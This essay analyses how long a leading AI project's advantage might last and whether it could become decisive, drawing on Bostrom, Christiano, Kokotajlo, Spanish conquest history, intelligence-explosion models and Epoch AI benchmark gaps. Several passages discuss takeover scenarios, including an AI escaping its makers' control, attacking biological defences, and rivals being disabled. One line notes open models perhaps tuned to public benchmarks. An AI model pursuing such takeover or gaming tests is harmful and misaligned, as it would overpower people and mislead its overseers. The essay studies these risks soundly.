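# The First Decisive Lead in AI: How Long It Might Last and What Its Holder Could Make Permanent

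## What a decisive lead is and who could hold one

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advantage so large that no rival or alliance of rivals could stop its holder from imposing its will on the rest of the world. There is no evidence that any company or government has held one. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than any human could dictate the future.

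It reached policy circles about a decade later. According to Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, two essays of 2024 did most to spread the view that the United States must get to such AI before China does. They were by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of its competitor OpenAI. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". A commission that advises the US Congress then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

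### The vocabulary

An AI project is any body that builds AI systems under a single direction, whether a company, a government programme or a group of states acting together. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given time. A project working at the frontier needs compute, the hardware on which it trains and runs its models. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but still needs compute to run it.

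A capability lead is the distance between the most capable project and the next one. It can mean a number of months, a difference in what the systems can do, or ideas that the follower has not yet had. People who think a modest lead might suddenly grow usually point to a possible intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress that would begin once AI systems did the research that improves AI.

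Bostrom calls a decisive lead a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one if its advantages, technological and other, are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it ever tries. A holder that tried and succeeded might create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) said this agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The term is broader than world government. It covers a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed.

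Lock-in means that an arrangement has become extremely hard to reverse, possibly permanently. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technology could make a singleton stable forever, so a singleton might produce lock-in.

### Being ahead and what may come of it

A lead is not always decisive. According to Mateusz, the United States was more powerful by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in all three, though that is a harsh verdict on Iraq, where the old regime did fall. A holder may also have a decisive advantage and not use it, as was arguably true of the United States during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. A holder that does use its advantage may gain only temporary supremacy if the order it sets up collapses once rivals recover.

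Writers on AI often treat gaining a lead, using it to dominate rivals and making that dominance permanent as a single claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert opinion and describes one such view, the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI systems take over AI research and progress compounds, so that even a small lead widens until nobody can close it. The leader uses its better AI to develop new weapons and defences, including cyberattacks that might disable a rival's ability to retaliate. It uses these, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI programme, and its dominance is then permanent. Any of these steps could fail even if the earlier ones held. For instance, a lead might widen without producing anything that could defeat a nuclear power. Amadori and colleagues also point out that a state that won the race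 might not stay stable at home.

The window is the time the holder would have to act. It opens when one project's lead becomes decisive and closes when a rival or coalition of rivals can resist the holder. There may be no visible sign of either moment.

It is hard to tell when a lead becomes decisive, because that depends on who would win a contest that has not taken place. The leader can test its own systems, but it would also have to know its rivals' defences, including hidden ones, and how well weapons that had never been used would work. Another difficulty is conversion time, the time the holder needs to turn better AI into a particular kind of power such as military control. A project might have the most capable system in the world for months before that system gave it any physical force, and well-informed people could disagree about whether its lead was already decisive.

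It is hard to tell when a decisive lead ends, for similar reasons. A rival can end it without catching up if it can make domination fail or not worthwhile, and it may prefer to keep that ability secret. The end can be unclear even in hindsight. The Soviet Union had the bomb in 1949, but Bostrom thought the American advantage might have remained decisive for some time afterwards.

### Bostrom's argument and Christiano's reply

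Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised for an online reading group the three main premises of Bostrom's case that the frontrunner might gain a decisive advantage. One is that the leader in a strategically important technology has usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. Bostrom took this range from six twentieth-century races between the superpowers, where the gaps ran from about one month to about sixty months.

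Another premise concerns how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to strongly superhuman, a transition Bostrom calls the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, it will be shorter than almost any recorded lag between competing projects, so the first project will finish it before the next one starts. Many projects will go through a takeoff that lasts decades at the same time, and none will necessarily be far ahead of the others.

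The middle case is less obvious, and Bostrom worked through it with numbers. In his example, the takeoff lasts twelve months and the leader enters it six months before its nearest rival. A system takes nine months to reach the crossover point, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and its explosive growth comes in the last three months. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, the rival is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability is now far larger.

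Bostrom chose these figures, which are not estimates, to show that a decisive advantage does not require a takeoff of days or weeks. Grace also raised the difficulty that, in the slow phase before the crossover, most of an AI system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the system.

The remaining premise is that the leader can keep others from catching up. Diffusion, the spread of a technology by trade, publication, hiring, copying or theft, works against every leader. Bostrom expected it to weaken when the gap is large. A follower too far behind may be unable to absorb what the leader is doing, and a leader far enough ahead may be able to stop its leaks or sabotage its competitors. A leader whose research is done by an AI system would also have no disgruntled research staff for a rival to poach. The twelve-month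 example depends heavily on this premise. If left alone, the rival would reach strong superintelligence in month eighteen, so the leader has about half a year to disable it.

In a reply for the same reading group, AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread across the world, or at least across an alliance. A small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group also has a reason to sell, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. War weakens that reason, since selling may arm the enemy, but Christiano expected groups to form alliances that would spread the technology even then, until a handful of factions shared it.

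He estimated that a small group with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like ten thousand times more productive to outcompete the world. Its output would then be worth ten trillion dollars, and Christiano noted in the discussion that followed that this would still be a modest fraction of the total. A thousandfold gain would leave the group smaller than the world's militaries. The multiple depends heavily on the project's starting budget. A project that already spent a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same output.

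One reader objected that a project does not have to outproduce the whole economy. The reader argued that it might be enough for a project to overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere, and that it could steal what it could not make. Christiano answered that war takes large investments in people and equipment, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take other people's. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who disagrees with this school, says it expects other projects to be only slightly less powerful than the leader and coalitions to form to counterbalance the leader.

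The two positions differ over whether AI capability will jump and whether others will see the jump coming. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he thought such changes unlikely. Without them, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### A decisive advantage without a sudden jump

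Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* (2016) argues that a general jump in capability would be sufficient but is not necessary. An AI needs only some offensive ability that exceeds the defences against it. If it could overpower humanity's defences against biological attack, and was moderately good at logistics and production, it might not need to be greatly superior in anything else. Sotala draws on the security writer Bruce Schneier for reasons to think that attack is often easier than defence. Attackers adopt new technology sooner, and they need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time. Schneier himself thinks society has mostly won anyway, because attackers could not do enough damage, but he leaves open whether this will last as technology advances.

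The threshold also depends on who is attacking. A system indifferent to human life can use methods that would defeat the purpose of a system that values it, and an attacker that relies on its victims' power stations has to be able to run them afterwards. Sotala was writing about AI systems that act for themselves. Human holders face stricter conditions, since a government that released a plague would have to protect its own citizens from it, and domination requires surviving people and a surviving economy. A narrow edge in one kind of attack therefore makes it easier to cause a catastrophe but helps much less with controlling the world.

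### Cortés and Pizarro

No group has ever dominated the whole world, so people who want a historical test of a decisive lead often turn to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The small size of the Spanish forces makes the comparison look strong. Hernán Cortés marched on the Aztec empire in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. According to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*, Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532.

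These figures leave out most of the army. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, first fought Cortés and then joined him, providing tens of thousands of warriors, food and a safe retreat. The archaeologist David Carballo judges in *Native conquistadors* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press, that the invasion would have been impossible without such allies. Kokotajlo estimates in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that they made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Restall shows in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

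Smallpox also helped Cortés. It arrived in the spring of 1520 with a second Spanish expedition. On 30 June forces led by Cuitlahuac drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and nearly destroyed his army, but Cuitlahuac died of smallpox before the end of the year, after eighty days as ruler. His young successor had no time to regain control of the subject towns, and Cortés took them one at a time, often by diplomacy. The death toll is disputed. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, rejects both the claim that the outbreak was mild and the old estimate that half the population died. Smallpox also killed allies of the Spaniards, including the Tlaxcalan ruler who had argued for staying loyal to Cortés.

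The evidence from Peru is weaker. The emperor Huayna Capac died in 1527 of an illness that may have been smallpox, his eldest son died soon after, and the civil war that followed gave Pizarro factions to ally with. According to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, geneticists have found the virus in the remains of two of thirteen people at an Inca-period burial site in northern Chile. That is the first direct molecular evidence of smallpox there in the early colonial period, but it does not show that the disease arrived before Pizarro.

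Technology gave the Spaniards a real but limited advantage. Kokotajlo notes that their guns took two minutes to reload, that many of the men gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth, and that they came close to annihilation several times. According to the news outlet ICT, Restall nonetheless counts Spanish steel among the causes of the Aztec defeat, along with disease and local political rivalries.

Cortés had no decisive advantage when he landed. He gained one over two years because he was strong enough for local powers to think him worth joining. Kokotajlo generalizes from this that a takeover is largely a diplomatic process of getting people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next. This model conflicts with Christiano's calculation, which compares one project with the rest of the world combined. Christiano expected coalitions to form against the leader, but in Mexico local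 powers joined Cortés. It is unclear whether that would happen again. Kokotajlo also guesses that between half a dozen and a dozen other Spanish parties wandered the Americas, found little and starved, so the famous cases are not representative.

The Tlaxcaltecs' choice also shows that people can misread the opening of a window even when they are close to it. They were used to victors who took tribute and left the local government alone, but Spain was building an empire that it would rule directly. They spent the rest of the century pressing Spain to recognize their partial autonomy.

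### Companies, states and coalitions

A company that led the world in AI would hold a decisive advantage only if it could resist its own government as well as its competitors. Its staff, compute and bank accounts lie within the territory of a state that can tax it, break it up or take it over, and Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their soil that they believed to be close to a takeoff. If the government backed the company instead, it would be unclear which of them held the advantage. Grace stresses that the people who build a system may be quite different from the people who decide what it does. If a company sold its AI widely, the AI might end up doing most of the world's work for thousands of separate customers, and nobody would have a decisive advantage even though the AI was immensely powerful.

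A state already has an army, a police force and legal authority over the companies on its territory, so its conversion time should be shorter. But its rivals also have armies, and some have nuclear weapons. They would probably be more alarmed by a government programme than by a company's new product.

A coalition pools its members' compute and talent, and those members are no longer likely challengers. In Amodei's "entente strategy", as Mateusz describes it, a group of democracies would gain a clear advantage and then offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. But more people would know the secrets, and more governments would have to agree on what to do with the lead. The member whose laboratories built the system might also gain a decisive lead over its partners. If the system's makers, whoever they were, lost control of it, the AI itself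 would hold the advantage.

What any of these holders could achieve depends on three variables: duration, secrecy and restraint. Duration is the length of the window. It depends largely on the rivals' catch-up time, which is how long they need to reach the leader's current capability, and it helps the holder only if it is longer than the conversion time. Secrecy affects how rivals behave. If they do not know they are behind, they have less reason to hurry, steal or strike, but if they only suspect it, they may act on a bad guess. Restraint is the holder's choice not to use a decisive lead, or to use it only within limits. The three are not independent. For example, a government that expects its lead to last a few weeks may conclude it has to act at once, while one that expects ten years can wait, and may be under different leadership when it decides.

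## Leads measured in time and leads measured in capability

A six-month lead is short when AI improves slowly but may be enormous when it improves fast. Bostrom's twelve-month example relied on a burst of explosive growth at the end. Daniel Kokotajlo tried to show that a lead could become decisive without such a burst. He later found an error in his argument that illustrates the difference between a lead in time and a lead in capability.

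### Kokotajlo's argument of 2019

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted his opponents' assumption of a soft takeoff, meaning a gradual one spread over years. Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo argued that even in that future there was a chance of 30 per cent or more that a single project would gain a decisive advantage.

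He claimed that several times in the past three hundred years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. To quantify this, he borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. His evidence came mostly from weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, so thoroughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, the newer side would keep winning until it ran out of ammunition.

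Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, was fairly confident of this claim. But better weapons don't guarantee conquest. Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade for fuel and other supplies, and the industry of 1910 could not have provided nearly enough of them, so German tanks might have run out of fuel before they reached the Atlantic.

The next step is to scale the lead to the speed of progress. If thirty years was enough in the industrial era, three years should be enough when progress runs ten times as fast, and about four months when it runs a hundred times as fast. This assumes that the number of advances separating the two sides decides the contest, however quickly those advances came. It leaves out the time needed to turn advances into working equipment. A state thirty years ahead has already put its new ships and aircraft into service, while a project four months ahead may have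 little more than designs.

Kokotajlo thought leads of 0.3 to 3 years were already common in technology, and he treated a year as a normal lead for a heavily funded project. In his later scenario *AI 2027*, published with four co-authors in 2025, the rivals are three to nine months behind the leading company, near the bottom of that range.

The hard part was showing that a project could keep such a lead while others were innovating too. Kokotajlo's opponents said that the project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He answered with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use all published discoveries plus its own hoard. The other projects make more discoveries in total, but no project can use another's hoard, so the one with the largest hoard has the most to work with. It also adds to its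 hoard slightly faster than the runner-up, so the gap between them grows.

Leaks and sales could shrink a project's hoard of technology. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because the staff would still be human, or sales to do so, because investors already let AI companies go for years without a profit. England tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single project does.

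In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", continuing to use public research but no longer publishing their own. One of them has a year's lead, which leaks and sales cut to six months. By then, he wrote, six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But he had assumed progress at ten to a hundred times the industrial pace, which would make six months worth 5 to 50 years. His figure requires a speed-up three times as large. He also doubted that rivals could pool their research effectively, because he thought AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. If they did succeed, their coalition might itself gain the advantage.

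### The mistake

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough and that such leads are common, but he gave up the claim that a project had a good chance of keeping one. He had measured the lead in ideas when he argued that it would grow, but in years when he argued that it would be decisive. Many readers had attacked this step of the original post, but as far as he could tell, none had noticed the confusion.

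A lead in ideas is the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. A lead in clock time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current number of ideas. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. Whether it will have that many depends on where its ideas come from.

### When each project makes its own progress

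If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the follower has to repeat all the leader's discoveries and reaches each point on the path a fixed time after the leader did. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating up the same ramp to a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows all the way up the ramp, but they are still three seconds apart on the motorway.

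Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, and its systems are 64 times as capable. In general, the ratio is 2 to the power L/D, where L is the lead in months and D is the doubling time in months. The lead in time is still six months in the fast case, because the follower progresses as quickly as the leader did at the same stage.

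"Twice as capable" has no agreed meaning, so researchers often use effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software that runs on it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put its growth in AI development at roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead is about a threefold difference in effective compute, and a three-year lead is a thousandfold difference. They cite an estimate by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might bring a thousand times as many copies of a system, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. These multiples don't translate directly into power over a rival.

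### When most progress is shared

Kokotajlo's correction concerns a leader that makes only a tenth of its new discoveries in-house and takes the rest from public research. In the car analogy, public research is a strong wind that now provides nine tenths of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second car just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

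In his example the leader has 100 hoarded ideas and the follower has 10, so the lead is 90 ideas. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to make up the difference. If public research then speeds up until the follower gains 300 ideas a year, the same 90-idea lead shrinks from three years to 0.3 years, or about four months.

The speed-up also shortens the lead that the holder needs, but the original argument still fails. At 30 ideas a year, a thirty-year lead is 900 ideas. At 300 ideas a year, 900 ideas take three years, so a three-year lead is now enough. But the leader is only 90 ideas ahead, which is a tenth of what it needs both before and after the speed-up. If the two projects had each done their own research, three years apart, the leader's 90-idea lead would have grown to 900 as the pace rose, and an ordinary lead would have become decisive.

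One reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo said it might, and that his own model was "a bit janky" on this point. He thought a model based on ideas would be strongly supported if historical data showed the necessary lead getting shorter as ideas came faster.

Which of the two cases applies depends on the share of progress made inside the leading project. Suppose the leader starts 90 ideas ahead, which was three years of progress at the old pace, and then gains 300 ideas a year. The follower does no research of its own and gains only those of the 300 that come from the public pool.

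| Share of the leader's progress made in-house | Ideas the follower gains each year | Lead after three years, in ideas | Lead after three years, in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 90 | 4 months |
| 10% | 270 | 180 | 8 months |
| 30% | 210 | 360 | 21 months |
| 50% | 150 | 540 | 3 years 7 months |

If the leader makes a tenth of its progress in-house, its lead in ideas doubles, but its lead in time shrinks by more than two years. It would need to make about 45 per cent of its progress in-house to stay three years ahead. This calculation is crude. The lead would be shorter if the follower had its own laboratories, and longer if the leader's private ideas helped it to find more.

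Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. On these numbers, the guess looks optimistic at the slow end of Christiano's range, where 360 ideas after three years is well short of 900. It looks reasonable at the fast end. If progress ran a hundred times as fast as in the industrial era, the same company would make 900 discoveries of its own in a year.

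The share depends partly on the project's size. A major country does more of the world's research than any one company, so it relies less on research from outside. This may be why Christiano's position was closer to Kokotajlo's than either had thought. In a remark quoted in the review, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted it only for smaller bodies such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could take it over, for instance with technologically enhanced lobbying.

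One reader of the review argued that leaks and spying depend on social habits, which may speed up much less than technology, so hoarding should become easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he could not say whether the effect was big enough to offset the automatic shrinkage of the lead. He did think a decisive advantage was more likely in this transition than in earlier ones. Another reader pointed out that new fields often start with a burst of easy discoveries and then slow down. Projects that pursue different capabilities will have their bursts at different times, so one may be far ahead in a single important area while its rivals lead elsewhere. A single number of ideas or months would then be a poor measure of who is ahead.

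*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) finds a similar divide in a model of two competing economies. In the model, diffusion erodes an early lead unless the feedback favouring the leader passes a threshold.

### The lag and the catch-up time

Even a lead in clock time can mean two different things. The lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities, and the catch-up time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capabilities. They are equal only if the follower takes as long to make that progress as the leader did.

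*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates leads in time from leads in capability, using a model where the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. In the simplest version, the follower's research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, so diffusion slows as the gap narrows. If the leader stops when it is G ahead, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

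In Gan's main example, which also allows for accelerating research, a follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because its own research is slow and it has less and less left to learn from the leader. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need six months. One with the leader's compute and no diffusion would need only 4.4 months, because hardware has improved since the leader covered the same ground.

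These figures are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a published scenario and calculated the 81 per cent from them. They still show that the same lag is compatible with very different catch-up times, and that a follower which copies a great deal may be further from catching up than it looks. That result depends on the follower learning from the leader. In Kokotajlo's model, by contrast, both projects learn from public knowledge, which would keep growing after the leader stopped.

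### What automated research would change

If AI systems took over AI research, progress would speed up, and more of it would probably happen inside the leading projects. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The estimate assumes that these AI systems would match human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. A company that had such an AI workforce and stopped publishing would depend little on public research. If its rivals automated their own research a few months later, their situation would be close to that of the two cars with no wind.

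How far the pace would rise depends on a contest between two effects. Better AI means more and better research labour, but discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. λ sets how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies proportionally more labour, so the equation becomes dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant.

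The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is λ divided by β. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growth in research effort, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Eventually r must fall below 1, because physical limits will stop further gains.

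Chan and colleagues use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from past progress in three subfields of AI. All three estimates are above the threshold of 1, but they are very uncertain. For two of them, the 90 per cent interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The evidence therefore favours acceleration but does not rule out that progress would fade.

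To work out how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software alone improves the efficiency of training. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months would begin at full automation, which has not happened. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision.

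A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the research labour more than doubles the pace, whereas the growth theory behind the equation usually caps λ at 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same r does not change the result much, with the tenfold speed-up taking about 23 months.

Suppose, using the same figures, that two projects with equal compute go through this acceleration six months apart. At the start, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good as the follower's. When the leader reaches the tenfold speed, its software is about fifty times as good as the follower's, although the follower is still six months behind.

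### What could slow it down

Of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues list, r measures diminishing returns, and the estimates of r may be wrong in either direction. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. They also leave out most improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what researchers have counted as better algorithms may be better data, or a handful of innovations that help mainly at large scale. If so, past software progress is an uncertain guide to what automated researchers could find with a fixed stock of chips.

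Research also needs compute for experiments and data for training. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, but in mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research has some of this advantage, and biology has less. If compute were the main limit, a lead in research ideas would matter less, and the project with the most hardware would be hard to outpace.

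Some tasks may resist automation and hold up all the others. A model by Davidson and three co-authors suggests that fast enough automation could overcome this, at least when AI is improving hardware as well as software. But there are no good data on which tasks would remain. The last friction is the time needed for training runs, which can take three months or more and which a larger workforce cannot simply skip. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would matter.

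### The time needed to go once round the loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on that last friction. He defines generation time as the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, from one AI system to the better system it helps build. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, so when r is above 1 they predict infinite capability at a finite date, which hardly anyone in the field takes literally. Ord shows that if improvement comes in steps, capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

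He illustrates the point with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. A rival six months behind would have completed only three doublings by the time the leader had completed all of them. But if no doubling can take less than, say, a month, only a limited number fit into any period, however much each one achieves.

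Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes it good at research and would soon run out. He considers it plausible that growth in an intelligence explosion would start at today's exponential rate, accelerate as AI shortened generation times, settle into a much faster exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

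If two projects are on the same path, the leader is ahead by as many generations as fit into its lead. If a generation takes three months and makes systems four times as capable, a six-month lead is two generations and a factor of 16. If the generation time falls to one month, the same lead is six generations and a factor of about 4,000. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would grow while the generation time was falling, hold steady during the fast exponential, and shrink when the leader levelled off. If both projects faced the same ceiling, the follower would reach it six months after the leader. The leader could therefore lose its whole advantage in capability even if the follower never narrowed the six-month gap, so the months before the ceiling would matter most to a leader that wanted to act.

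Ord remarks in his introduction that AI-driven research would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all dynamic more likely. He does not model two competing projects. The remark holds if the rival has to make the same advances independently, but is much weaker if the rival shares in most of the leader's progress.

Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of human-only progress every year. A six-month lead would then be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive lead is thirty years of industrial-era progress, so whether those five years would meet it depends on how much faster AI was already advancing than industrial technology did.

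According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an intelligence explosion could quickly put one competitor far ahead in the race to build artificial general intelligence, but it is doubtful that this would give it a decisive advantage. The leader would have to stay in control of its most powerful systems, and an explosion makes losing control more likely. Shorter generations would make this problem worse, because the leader's staff would have the least time to check each new system when the lead was growing fastest.

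## How long technological leads have lasted, in AI and before it

Bostrom's estimate that a leader is usually a few months to a few years ahead is based on six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. Four were to build weapons, and two were to put a satellite and then a person into space. Each gap below is the time between the two countries' first tests or flights, except for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, where it is the time between deployments.

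| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
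| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

Half of these gaps were shorter than a year, but the length of some depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of August 1953 drew only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a full two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the Americans. Alan Shepard flew in space for fifteen minutes in May 1961, but no American orbited the Earth until February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

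The second country in each race was a superpower that had made catching up a national priority. Other countries took far longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and China did not put a person into space until 2003. The table therefore suggests how long a lead lasts against a determined and well-funded rival, but one such rival may be enough to end a lead.

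Developers release better models every few months, so AI has no single event, like a first nuclear test, from which to date a lead. Researchers instead measure a lead by how much earlier the leader released a model as good as the follower's newest.

### One index, several answers

The research group Epoch AI combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

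For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model released by then and measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better. It treated scores within one point as equal. Through the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The fourteen-month gap arose because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese developer surpassed it until May 2024.

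Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the most advanced American models are closed, so this comparison largely overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

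The 2026 gap was 8 points, which equates to between four and eight and a half months depending on the method. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. The four-month figure is lower mainly because Epoch AI used a generous rule for deciding when an open model had caught up. Scores on the index are uncertain by two or three points, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average gap is six months. Epoch AI also compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

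The longer figures may be more accurate. Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

### Who chooses the tests

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. The model looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek itself had reported, but on CAISI's own tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

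CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

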